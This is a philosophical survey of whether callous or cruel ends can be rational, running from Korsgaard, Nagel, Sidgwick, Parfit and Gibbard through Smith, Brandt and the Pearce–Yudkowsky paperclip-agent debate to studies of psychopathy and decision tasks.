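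The public character of language shows that I can state my reasons and that you can understand them. But understanding a reason is different from adopting it, so the public character of language doesn't support this last step. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, and uses that knowledge to stop him. Korsgaard concedes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, other people's demands present us with what Kant called incentives, which we automatically consider as possible reasons. A callous person could therefore consider the stranger's plea and reject it.

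Beyleveld makes a related criticism, that the appeal to Wittgenstein bears only on whether you must recognise the stranger as a person. He thinks the obligation depends on an earlier assumption that your own objections oblige others just because you are human. Most people assume something like this, so the stranger's question has force against them. The immoralist must deny this assumption. If someone tormented him, he would want it to stop, but he couldn't say that his suffering obliged his tormentor to stop.

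Korsgaard thinks this denial has another unwelcome consequence. When a student and a busy teacher agree to meet at three o'clock tomorrow, we naturally think they are working out together what to do. If reasons are private, each only consults his own reasons and announces the result, until their announcements happen to match. That is a bleak picture of friendship and marriage, but it describes most bargaining well enough, and a callous person may only want good bargains from other people.

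### Nagel's analogy with one's own future

Korsgaard credits the stranger's question to Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which compares concern for other people with concern for one's own future. Howard, who refuses the injections, can serve as an example. He wants to avoid the needle today, but at fifty he will want to be alive. Most of us think his future interests give him a reason to have the injections now, even if having them would satisfy no desire he feels today.

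Nagel argues that a person must see the present as only one time among others that are equally real. Someone who gave weight only to what he wanted today would be dissociating himself from his own future. Similarly, a person must see himself as only one among many equally real people. If he thinks pain is a reason for action only when it is his own, he falls into what Nagel calls practical solipsism.

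The argument works only if Howard thinks his pain gives *anyone* a reason to relieve it, which philosophers call an agent-neutral reason. Once he accepts that, he can hardly deny that other people's pain gives him a reason too. But he might hold that each person has a reason to relieve their own pain, which is an agent-relative reason. This principle treats everybody alike and doesn't imply that other people are less real than he is. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel himself accepted that some reasons are agent-relative, although he still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it.

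The immoralist therefore has to hold that his agony, however terrible, is bad only for him. If he lay injured in the road, he could admit that passers-by who didn't care about him had no reason to stop. This is an unattractive view of one's own pain, and Korsgaard, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, holds that we can't avoid believing that our good matters more than this. She says that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. The immoralist has to deny that what is good for him is good absolutely.

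Howard also has a reason to treat his future self differently from other people, despite Nagel's analogy between them. He will still be the same person at fifty, so the pain he feels then will be his own, while his neighbour's pain never will be. Someone can care about his whole life and about nobody else while still recognising that other people are real.

### Sidgwick's dualism

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick compared concern for one's own future with concern for other people. He thought it self-evident that a person should care about every part of his own life, and not prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later. He found it just as evident that, from "the point of view of the Universe", one person's good matters no more than another's. He also saw that anyone who asks why he should sacrifice his happiness for other people can equally ask why he should sacrifice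 a present pleasure for a future one.

But Sidgwick didn't think this refuted egoism. If an egoist claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, we can reply that someone else's equal happiness is just as good. If he claims only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, Sidgwick saw no argument that would move him. Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was real and fundamental, and that nobody had shown why it shouldn't determine what a person ultimately aims at.

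Sidgwick concluded that self-interest and impartial benevolence both seem rational. They would never conflict if a just God, or some moral order in the universe, ensured that doing one's duty always served one's own interest, but he could not prove that either did. He called the result the dualism of the practical reason.

Self-interest favours leasing the land to the quarry, and benevolence favours leasing it to the clinic. On Sidgwick's view, the landowner has good reason to accept both principles but no rational way to rank them. This is less than rationalists hoped for, but it casts doubt on whether pure malice is rational, because neither principle would support her giving up some of her own happiness just to make her neighbours suffer.

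To defend selfishness, the immoralist must deny that benevolence has any rational authority over him, even though its authority seems as evident as that of prudence. If his reason is that he doesn't care about other people, someone who doesn't care about next year can dismiss prudence in the same way. If his reason is that other people are separate from him, he can keep prudence, but he needs to explain why that separateness cancels their claims on him rather than just weakening them.

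### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will occur on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would. Beforehand, though, he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday.

He has no false beliefs about this. He knows the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day. His preferences when he chooses can also satisfy the four axioms, with zero weight on Tuesday's pain. But he still seems irrational. Parfit's explanation is that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

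If Parfit is right, preferences can be consistent, well informed and still irrational. Hume would have disagreed, since he thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good. But if Hume is right, the man who chooses agony makes no mistake, which few people find easy to believe.

Rationalists would like to extend the verdict to selfishness by arguing that "it will happen to somebody else" is as poor a reason for indifference to pain as "it will happen on a Tuesday". Parfit also describes a man who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of him and very little about anyone further away, a boundary that looks as arbitrary as Tuesday. The boundary around oneself is different because a selfish person can say that he will feel his own pain and won't feel other people's, which is at least an intelligible reason to treat them differently. Parfit's examples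 therefore show that consistency may not be enough for rationality, but a further argument is needed to show that selfishness is irrational.

Consistency arguments do challenge people who care about some others but not all. An official who would never harm anyone in his own district, but ignores identical suffering just outside it, needs a reason for the difference. Distance might affect what he can do or what he has promised, but pain does not matter less because it occurs outside his district.

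### Caligula and the coherent eccentrics

In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), a response to Korsgaard, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula. Like the Roman emperor of popular legend, he delights in cruelty, and he wants to maximise other people's suffering. His aims fit together, he chooses the best means to them, and reflection doesn't make him want to change.

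Caligula is a harder case for rationalists than the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He needn't favour his own city, race or friends, because he wants all other people to suffer alike. We could even suppose that he wants everyone to suffer, himself included. A requirement to treat people equally wouldn't rule out that preference, because he would give everyone's welfare the same negative weight.

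Gewirth could reply that Caligula needs freedom to carry out his cruelties and must therefore claim it as a right. But Caligula can want freedom without thinking that anyone owes it to him. Korsgaard could say that he must value his own humanity as the source of his reasons, but he can treat his aims as important to him without thinking them important to anyone else. Unless someone can answer these objections, he seems to be a coherent agent whose ends are entirely evil.

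Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts this conclusion in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Walden explains in *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018) that, for constructivists, a thing has value if its value follows from the point of view of a creature that already values things. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard think every such point of view leads to some substantive values. Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks what follows depends on the values the creature starts with. Her Caligula would have reason to torture people, although everyone else would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

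Street tries to make such eccentrics less puzzling by asking what they would be like. She distinguishes two readings of Parfit's example, which the philosopher Richard Chappell discusses in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation for that Tuesday. On Sunday he might pay to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay more to move it back. Someone like this does look irrational, but we can explain why by the conflict between his earlier and later selves.

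On the other reading, he doesn't mind the pain even while he is having it, so we may doubt that he is in agony. Korsgaard's own account of pain supports this doubt, since she holds that pain is painful partly because we are inclined to fight the sensation. A man who calmly watches his hand burn and feels no wish to pull it away is not suffering in the usual sense.

Chappell thinks a third reading is better, and the example can avoid both problems. Suppose the man screams on Tuesday and hates every minute, but says even then that he would make the same choice again. His preferences about when to suffer haven't changed, and the agony is real. Street's theory implies that he has made no mistake. She can say that nobody is really like this, which is probably true, but the example doesn't need a real person to test whether coherence is enough.

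Cruel people in real life usually value other things too, such as affection or admiration, and their cruelty may defeat those aims, so we can often criticise them by their own standards. We can't criticise a fully coherent Caligula this way, because he is neither inconsistent nor misinformed about the facts. Anyone who defends him as rational must give up the claim that he is mistaken about what to do. They could still call him evil, fear him and lock him up, but they couldn't say that he had overlooked a reason. Those who think that he has must explain what he gets wrong.

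### Wedgwood's proposal

One explanation is that he is wrong about what is good. Ralph Wedgwood thinks that rational choice should follow the agent's beliefs about goodness. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood accepts that a rational agent maximises an expected value, but denies that this value is utility in the sense of a measure of preference. He begins by considering three accounts of what a preference is, and finds that none gives preferences the role that decision theorists need.

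Preferences are hard to equate with likings, because a liking usually responds to only part of a situation. You can like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, and it isn't irrational to have both feelings. Such likings don't put the options in a single order.

Preferences might instead be choices. Suppose you can't say that a career in the army is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as one in the church. If these are the only options, you can rationally choose either. If you are then offered a second army post that is identical except that it pays $500 more, you can no longer rationally choose the original post, but you can still choose the church. Wedgwood says that on this account you now prefer the church to the original post, although you didn't before, and that no fixed utilities could represent both facts.

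This is the weakest part of his case. You can prefer the better-paid post to the original one and still have no preference between the original post and the church. A set of utility functions can represent this if they all rank the better-paid post above the original but differ in where they rank the church.

Finally, preferences might be judgements about which option is better, but a rational person doesn't always choose the option she thinks is probably better. Suppose you are 60% confident that one medicine is better than another by 1 unit, and 40% confident that it is worse by 10. Its expected disadvantage is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units, so you should choose the other. Wedgwood concludes that you choose according to how good you expect each option to be, and that utility adds nothing to the explanation. He calls this kind of goodness choiceworthiness.

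His view changes what counts as a rational choice for anyone who doubts her own values. Suppose the landowner wants only her own gain but thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbours' welfare matters as much as hers, and a 90% chance that it doesn't matter. Suppose too that we can measure choiceworthiness on the same scale under both hypotheses, by adding her own welfare to her neighbours' welfare, weighted by how much theirs matters. The clinic scores 12 if their welfare matters and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected choiceworthiness is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3. The quarry scores −1 or 3, which gives 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 3 = 2.6. She should therefore lease to the clinic, even though she prefers the quarry. The quarry would be the rational choice only if she thought the chance that her neighbours' welfare matters was below about 7%.

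This result depends on the common scale, which is a strong assumption when the hypotheses disagree about what matters at all. Wedgwood also leaves open much of what makes an option choiceworthy. If the correct account of choiceworthiness were purely egoistic, a selfish person could satisfy his theory. So his proposal is compatible with the claim that callous ends are irrational, but proving that claim would also require an argument about which things are good and what a rational person should believe about them.

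An immoralist can escape this argument entirely by denying that anything is good apart from what people happen to want. But then even his own survival is worth choosing only in the sense that he wants it. If he accepts that some things really are worth choosing, he needs grounds for being almost certain that other people's welfare is not among them. His own indifference isn't evidence of that, any more than a man's indifference to pain on Tuesdays is evidence that such pain doesn't matter.

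## Whether full knowledge would change what a callous agent wants

Knowledge often changes what people want. Someone who learns that a well contains arsenic stops wanting to drink from it. Perhaps callous people would stop being callous if they knew enough. The landowner who gives no weight to her neighbours' welfare knows that the quarry will lower it by 4, but she may never have considered what it is like to live beside one. If she could eventually learn everything through science, including that, the knowledge might correct her ends as well as her means.

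### Williams's conditions for full rationality

In his essay *Internal and External Reasons*, Bernard Williams argued that what a person has reason to do depends on what they would want after deliberating well, starting from the desires they already have. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith summarised this view as three conditions that a fully rational agent must meet:

1. She believes nothing false.
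2. She knows every truth that bears on her choice.
3. Her deliberation is correct.

The first two require much more than using the best available evidence. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that someone who leaves a building because the fire alarm is ringing acts sensibly even if there is no fire, but that a fully rational agent would have known there was none.

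The third condition covers choosing means, imagining the options properly and working out what would satisfy a vague aim, such as having an entertaining evening. Smith added that the agent must be free of depression and similar states, and must try to justify her desires by fitting them into a coherent whole. Neither philosopher requires her to want anything in particular. If "correct deliberation" meant deliberation that ends in concern for others, full rationality would lead to such concern by definition.

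Correcting someone's beliefs can even change what they want for its own sake. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, imagines someone who loves dangerous sports for the thrill and then learns how much they frighten his family. He may try to lose his taste for danger. A man who cares deeply about his own happiness may discover that people think him selfish and distrust him, so he would be happier if he cared about it less.

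In both cases, the new fact changes what the person wants because it bears on something else they want. The thrill-seeker would have no reason to change if he neither loved his family nor needed their goodwill. The callous landowner has no desire that would make facts about her neighbours' suffering matter to her, although news that they were planning revenge might change her mind.

### Whether fully rational agents would agree

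Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, whatever they had wanted at first. If he is right, a cruel person and a kind person would want the same things once both were fully rational.

Fully rational agents could still have different tastes. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that each should go to the bar that serves what he likes, because Smith counts a person's tastes as part of his circumstances. Ideals are different, as Sobel shows with an example from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Fully rational agents would therefore have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and share the same ideals. The coherent Caligula could regard cruelty as a taste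 that people should indulge if they have it, and still meet all three conditions.

Smith relied mainly on people searching for a systematic justification of their desires. Hubin describes a case in which this might work. Two people want their own friends to flourish and don't care about strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that would justify this, find none that they are willing to defend, and come to care about everyone. But Hubin sees no reason to expect agreement between someone who wants others to flourish for its own sake and someone who wants them to suffer and die. Each could arrange their desires into a perfectly unified whole without coming any closer to agreeing.

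People who start with the same desires might also end up with different ones after deliberating. Hubin compares desires to observations, which many theories can fit equally well. Suppose a woman cares about her family and not about strangers. She could make her desires more uniform by caring about strangers too, or by ceasing to care about her family except when they are useful to her. Smith's account has no standard for desires independent of deliberation, which he would need to say that only the first change is correct.

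Smith's evidence for convergence was historical. He held that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has settled disputes that once looked hopeless, such as the one over slavery. Sobel replies that many successful moral arguments contained factual errors, relied on religious authority, addressed people in no position to object, or appealed to values the audience already held. Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree for good reasons. The philosopher Zarpentine cites Richard Rorty's view that sad and sentimental stories explain the moral progress of the past two centuries better than growth in knowledge.

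Even agreement among all humans wouldn't prove the claim, because it concerns every possible rational agent. If human agreement were enough, Sobel remarks, it would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". The history still matters in practice, because most callous people care about somebody, and an argument can start from that concern.

Smith also held that if fully rational agents did not converge, nobody would have a reason to do anything. On that view, one fully rational Caligula could leave everyone else without a reason to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and he finds it coherent that people's own projects give them reasons that other people don't share.

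In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier book gave the wrong answer about how we can criticise what people want for its own sake, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles, one similar to a deontological principle (a duty that holds whatever the consequences) and the other concerned with consequences. He bases them on the idea that an ideal agent, simply as an agent, wants to help other agents exercise their capacities and not to hinder them.

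*Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends this approach against the charge that its premises are indefensible. Enoch, who examines it critically in *Constitutivism*, is known for asking why anyone should care about being an agent in the required sense. A person might be content to be a "shmagent", who deliberates and acts much as agents do but lacks the desires that the philosopher treats as essential to agency. Smith's new argument therefore faces much the same difficulty as Gewirth's and Korsgaard's. It also no longer depends on the claim that learning more facts would change what a callous person wants.

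### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more psychological test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and sees which desires remain. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, although no therapist steers the person towards approved values. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process or result from it. For example, a man who has feared all dogs since one bit him in childhood might lose the fear by reflecting often enough on how rarely dogs bite.

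Brandt used this idea of a rational person to support a form of utilitarianism. He argued that a perfectly benevolent rational person would favour whichever moral system could produce the most happiness for all sentient creatures, after allowing for burdens such as guilt, lost freedom and the effort of moral education.

Adrian Piper objects that Brandt's argument is a tautology, because someone who is assumed to want to maximise happiness will of course choose the system that maximises it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that Brandt set out to derive a moral theory from value-free premises but included benevolence among them. Brandt himself conceded that cognitive psychotherapy might not make a selfish person benevolent. Piper adds that it could easily have the opposite effect. After enough exposure to the facts, a benevolent woman might give up her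 optimistic belief that people are naturally entitled to happiness, and look after herself instead.

Piper's objection is right if Brandt meant to show that reason alone favours utilitarianism. Brandt's argument could still help people who are already benevolent decide which moral rules to support, but it gives a selfish person no reason to join them.

Another problem with using vivid exposure as a test of rationality is that it could change which of a person's desires is stronger without teaching him anything new. Howard refuses his injections because the thought of the needle is so vivid. Dwelling on it might strengthen his refusal, while thinking often about his death at fifty might weaken it. The result could depend on how his nerves respond to each picture. Someone who enjoys cruelty might likewise want it more after repeatedly and vividly imagining suffering.

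### Pearce and Yudkowsky on Jane's hamburger

The philosopher David Pearce defended a more direct route from knowledge to concern in the comments under the *Decision Theory FAQ*. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the FAQ with crazy88, had described an ideal agent as perfectly rational, with infinite computing power, and had illustrated some decision rules with a diner called Jane. She doesn't know whether the chef at a new restaurant can cook monkfish, so a cautious rule tells her to order a hamburger. Pearce, a vegan, objected that nobody had considered the cow. His argument runs roughly as follows:

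1. An ideally rational agent has a complete and accurate model of the world.
2. The world includes first-person facts, meaning facts about what an experience is like for the creature that has it.
3. The cow's preference not to die is stronger than Jane's preference for a hamburger.
4. Jane puts her own preference first because she feels it directly and grasps the cow's only dimly. That is a limit on her knowledge, and it doesn't make her preference more important.
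5. An agent without this limit would weigh every preference by its strength, whoever had it.

Pearce thinks natural selection gave each of us the illusion of being at the centre of the world, because creatures with that illusion left more descendants. He compares Jane with someone who raids her own pension fund because she can't yet feel what it will be like to be old and poor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied that modelling the world accurately means predicting it accurately. He imagined an agent that wants only to increase the number of paperclips. This agent would learn everything about your suffering, including why it matters so much to you, if doing so helped it produce paperclips. It would still not be moved, because it cares only about paperclips. Yudkowsky also said that he knows exactly why a villain in his own fiction wants to kill people, and could write a heartfelt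 defence of the urge from the villain's point of view, without feeling the urge himself.

### Whether understanding pain includes being moved by it

Yudkowsky is clearly right about the ability to predict, which is useful even to a torturer. But by understanding, Pearce also means knowing what an experience is like. Someone could predict everything a bat does and still not know what it is like to find one's way by echoes. Similarly, an agent who could predict every scream without knowing what pain feels like would lack some knowledge, and many callous people may be in a similar position.

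It is doubtful that knowing what pain is like involves feeling it, or that feeling it would make a callous agent want to end another creature's pain. This knowledge would produce concern only if both were true.

A woman who had severe toothache last year still knows what it is like, and she can think about it calmly today without being in pain. Pearce could answer that her memory is only a faint copy, and that a perfect understanding would be as bad as the original toothache. His example is people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched, and he finds it hard to imagine two of them having a fist fight.

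Suppose he is right, and understanding the neighbours fully means feeling what they feel. While the landowner thinks about them, she feels a fraction *f* of their gains and losses as her own. The clinic is then worth 2 + 10*f* to her and the quarry 3 − 4*f*, so she prefers the clinic once *f* exceeds 1/14, or about 7%. But she could sign the quarry's lease and stop thinking about the neighbours, which would leave her with her original 3. Someone who suffers when others suffer wants her own suffering to stop, and ignoring them may be easier than helping them.

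If she could never look away and felt everything in full, *f* would be 1 and she would choose exactly as an altruist does, even if she were still entirely selfish, because the quarry would hurt her as much as it hurt her neighbours. Her knowledge would have changed her own welfare, as a plot summary can spoil a novel, but it wouldn't have shown that she was wrong to ignore other people's pain when it didn't hurt her.

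Pearce also argues that people who enjoy cruelty misunderstand their victims. Terror isn't enjoyable for the person who feels it, so in his view a sadist who enjoys watching it has let his own pleasure distort his idea of what the victim feels. Some cruel people probably do deceive themselves like this. But a clear-headed Caligula enjoys his victims' terror because he knows how dreadful it is for them, and he would be disappointed to learn that they were pretending. The argument also doesn't apply to a merely indifferent agent, who takes no pleasure in their terror that could distort his idea of it.

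Yudkowsky suggested that happiness seems desirable in itself because of the way a mind registers its own motivation. Pearce answered that some drugs are said to produce bliss without desire, and that changes to the brain's chemistry can produce desire without pleasure. This answer seems to damage Pearce's own case, because if feeling and motivation can occur separately, a mind might feel a perfect copy of someone's pain and still have no urge to end it.

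### The word "rational" and the minds that are possible

Part of this dispute is about the word "rational". Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong use it only in the epistemic and instrumental senses, while Pearce thinks a definition that lets Jane favour herself builds a bias into the theory. Suppose both sides agreed that an agent could know everything, including what every pain feels like, choose perfectly effective means and still not care about anyone else. They might still argue about whether to call her rational, but they could agree that she lacked impartiality, and they would predict the same behaviour from her.

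But Pearce also doubts that such an agent could exist. Another participant in the discussion proposed "Cow Satan", who has studied slaughter for centuries and experienced it in simulation, but still gives the cow's preference a weight of zero. Pearce replied that Cow Satan is impossible because the idea contains a hidden contradiction. If he is right, complete knowledge would rule out callousness, whether or not we call callousness irrational.

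Nobody in the discussion showed that the idea of Cow Satan is contradictory, but being able to describe him doesn't prove that he is possible, since people can also describe things that turn out to make no sense. A preference that gives the cow no weight can be consistent, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because Pearce's claim is about what a mind with complete first-person knowledge would be like. The claim remains open because philosophers disagree about whether pain could feel as it does without moving whoever feels it. Pearce admitted that he didn't know what a vastly more intelligent being would do, but his claim requires every fully informed mind to care, so a single possible exception would be enough for Yudkowsky's case. People can remember a toothache calmly, which suggests that knowledge and motivation are separable.

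### Discovering moral facts

A moral realist, who believes that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants, can argue without relying on shared feelings. If other people's pain gives everyone a reason to prevent it, someone who doesn't believe this is missing a truth. Anyone able to master mathematics and physics should be able to find that truth, since it would be odd for a general ability to reason to fail on just one subject. The callous landowner would not meet Williams's second condition until she found it.

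Smith couldn't make this argument in *The Moral Problem*. As Zarpentine points out, Smith defined what is desirable as what fully rational agents would want, so his definition would have been circular if those agents had to know already what is desirable. The realist avoids this circularity by holding that moral facts don't depend on what rational agents want.

The comparison with mathematics has a weakness, however, because mathematical mistakes tend to lead to contradictions or engineering failures, and a consistently callous view of morality needn't lead to either. Knowing what people *believe* about right and wrong helps the paperclip agent predict what they will do, but whether those beliefs are true would make no difference to its choices. In the terms of Good's theorem, information about whether they are true is therefore worth nothing to it.

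The realist can answer that we discover some truths about value just by thinking, such as that agony on a future Tuesday matters. Anyone who agrees that Parfit's man is making a mistake will find this plausible. But such thinking has to start from what seems true to the thinker, and it may not seem to the callous agent that other people's pain matters at all.

If she did discover the moral facts, she might not act on them. There is a puzzle about how moral beliefs could move anyone, and Smith named his book after it. Three claims are each plausible, but they conflict:

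- Moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts.
- A rational person who makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it.
- A belief can't motivate anyone without a separate desire.

Smith proposed that to judge an act right is to believe that one would want to do it if fully rational. A landowner who believed this about leasing to the clinic but had no desire at all to do so would be irrational by her own standards. This explains well why people feel uneasy when they ignore their own moral judgements. But the charge applies only if she believes that full rationality would make her want to lease to the clinic, and the objections to convergence give her good grounds for doubting that. Copp (1997) argues in *Belief, reason, and motivation* that Smith fails to show that people unmoved by their moral judgements are irrational. Noordhof (1999) argues in *Moral requirements are still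 not rational requirements* that moral requirements can give a person reasons if she has the right perceptual capacity or if other people have instilled the right desires in her. Noordhof thinks that Smith confuses rationality with sagacity, which we can't legitimately expect of everyone.

Yudkowsky, who thinks that moral judgements can be true or false, rejects the second claim. In his view, the paperclip agent could know which acts are right and be no more moved by that than we are by knowing which acts would produce the most paperclips. Even if, as a realist may insist, anyone who recognises a reason and doesn't respond to it is irrational, teaching such a person more facts wouldn't help, because she would no longer be ignorant of anything.

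A callous person might also prefer to avoid learning things that would change what she wants. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that learning doesn't change the agent's utility function. Suppose the landowner expects that a course in ethics would make her care about her neighbours and lease to the clinic. That would leave her 1 unit worse off by her present standards, so she has a reason to skip the course, much as Ulysses had a reason to have his crew tie him to the mast.

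## What research on psychopathy shows about rational choice

We described the callous landowner as patient, well informed and consistent, but real callous people may be different. Psychopathy is the closest thing to her character that psychologists measure, and philosophers have used it as evidence on both sides of the argument about reason and morality. According to *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (Jurjako and Malatesti, 2016), philosophers who base morality on feeling treat psychopaths as real examples of people who are rational and immoral. Rationalists reply that psychopaths are not fully rational, so their indifference to others doesn't show that reason permits such indifference.

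### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The standard measure of psychopathy in offenders is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the psychologist Robert Hare and his collaborators developed. A trained clinician interviews the person, studies their files and gives them 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, so the maximum is 40. Clinicians in North America usually count someone as psychopathic at 30 points or more, and those in Europe often use 25.

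Eight of the items describe how a person treats others and how little they feel: superficial charm, an inflated sense of self-worth, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness and refusing to take responsibility. Most of the other twelve describe a disorderly life, such as impulsivity, irresponsibility, poor self-control and a lack of realistic long-term goals, and three are about a criminal record.

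The abstract callous agent would not count as a psychopath on this test. Full marks on all eight items about coldness and deceit would give him 16 points. If he also lived off other people and had many casual partners and several short marriages, he would reach 22, still below both cut-offs. To pass either, he would need points for things like impulsiveness, aimlessness or trouble with the law.

*Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) uses the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale because it is quicker and doesn't require criminal records. Respondents rate 26 statements from 1 to 4, so totals run from 26 to 104. Sixteen statements form a "primary" scale, which covers selfishness, manipulation and lack of concern for others. The other ten form a "secondary" scale, which covers impulsive and self-destructive behaviour. One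 statement is "I often admire a really clever scam", but none is about whether the respondent has broken the law.

People who score high on the primary scale, which measures callousness, also tend to score high on the secondary scale, which measures impulsiveness. This makes it hard to study callousness separately. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, compared male students with high and low total scores. The high scorers averaged about 40 on the primary scale and 26 on the secondary one, while the low scorers averaged 26 and 19. Either trait could therefore explain a difference in the groups' behaviour. Self-reports may also be unreliable because psychopathy includes lying.

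A personality scale records a mixture of what people want, feel, believe and habitually do, so even a perfect score for callousness would not be a preference in the decision theorist's sense. The landowner's weight *w*, by contrast, measures how much of her own welfare she would give up for one unit of her neighbours' welfare.

Psychopathy is also distinct from criminality. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues, 2024) used PCL-R scores for 35 German inmates, nearly all imprisoned for violent or sexual offences. The median score was 17, and only five men reached the European cut-off. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* (Scheeff, Jusyte and Schönenberg, 2018) compared 52 violent offenders with 46 other people on another self-report scale. The offenders scored higher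 overall, but about three-quarters of the gap came from the questions on criminal tendencies. On callousness, the offenders averaged 2.45 and the comparison group 2.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Balbuena and colleagues also point out that most people with strong psychopathic traits are not violent.

### Maibom's argument from learning tasks

Since the 1950s, experiments have suggested that psychopathic offenders are often bad at learning from punishment. In 1957 David Lykken used a "mental maze" with 20 decision points. At each point, one of four levers moved the participant to the next point, and one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants pressed the shock levers more often than other people.

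In 1987, Newman, Patterson and Kosson introduced a card game in which players start with 10 chips. They win a chip for each face card and lose one for each number card, and they can stop at any time. The chance of losing rises by ten percentage points after every ten cards. If it starts at 10%, a player can expect to gain 20 chips from the first forty cards, break even on the next ten and lose 30 on the last fifty. Anyone who played all hundred cards would end up with nothing. Psychopathic adults kept playing for longer than others.

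The Iowa gambling task uses four decks of cards. Ten cards from either risky deck win $1,000 and lose $1,250, while ten from either safe deck win $500 and lose $250. Psychopathic participants were worse than others at learning to avoid the risky decks, and they lost more.

The philosopher Heidi Maibom used results like these in *Moral Unreason* (2005) to argue that psychopaths have impaired practical reason. As Jurjako and Malatesti present it, her argument starts from a principle, going back to Kant, that anyone who wills an end must, if rational, also will the necessary means within their power. The participants want to succeed at the task, so they need to learn which responses bring punishment. Psychopaths learn this less well than other people, so Maibom concludes that they fail to will the means to their own ends. If she is right, they are poor examples of rational immorality, because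 they can't pursue even their own interests rationally.

Jurjako and Malatesti reply that the argument depends on what "within their power" means. If a means counts as within someone's power whenever success required it, then every failure is irrational, including that of a man who shoots at his friend's attacker and accidentally hits the friend. If it counts whenever most people would have used it, then a blind man who picks apples by taste is irrational for not going by their colour. For a failure to be irrational, the means must have been accessible to the person's own mind, and the experiments don't show that it was. Jurjako and Malatesti think the results suggest that psychopaths are sometimes unaware of the relevant means.

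Maibom thinks psychopaths are like Howard, who refuses injections he knows he needs. Jurjako and Malatesti think they may be more like the man who drinks petrol because he falsely believes it is gin. Similarly, a card player who hasn't noticed that he is now likely to lose will keep playing, even if he reasons perfectly from ends to means.

Jurjako and Malatesti are right that we can't tell from a poor score which fault someone has. But their reply works only as a defence of the psychopath's instrumental rationality. The cards were on the screen, so a player who repeatedly missed what they showed formed beliefs that fitted the evidence badly, which is an epistemic fault.

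The experiments also rely on assumptions about what the participants wanted. The instructions for the card game told people to play as many cards as they liked, and the Iowa task used pretend money, so someone who enjoyed gambling had little reason to stop. Since nobody else gained or lost anything, even a proven fault in the participants' choices might come from the impulsive side of psychopathy and have nothing to do with callousness.

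### Missing a fact and failing to use it

In *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025) investigated what kind of information people with these traits miss. They tested 86 Dutch-speaking adults from the general public, 36 of them men, and deliberately included many with very high or very low scores for these traits. In each of 160 rounds, participants guessed whether a card would be blue or green and bet between one and ten points on being right. They could go by which colour had been winning, or by a video of an adviser holding up the card he recommended. At some stages the odds on the colours kept changing, and at others the adviser kept switching between helpful and misleading advice.

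People with higher psychopathy scores did worse when the adviser's reliability kept changing, with a correlation of about −0.24. When the odds on the cards kept changing, the correlation was only −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. High scorers took the adviser's advice about as often as other people and bet about as much. They seem to have been just as confident, but worse at tracking when to trust the adviser.

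This result weakly supports Jurjako and Malatesti, because it suggests that high scorers missed information. The correlation of −0.24 accounts for less than 6% of the variation in how participants ranked. Driessen and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they call the findings exploratory. With only 86 people, the gap between the two correlations is also too small to show that psychopathic traits affect learning about people more than learning about cards. The researchers suggest that high scorers may instead have trouble with any indirect source, whether or not it is a person, since participants could judge the adviser only indirectly, by seeing which card won.

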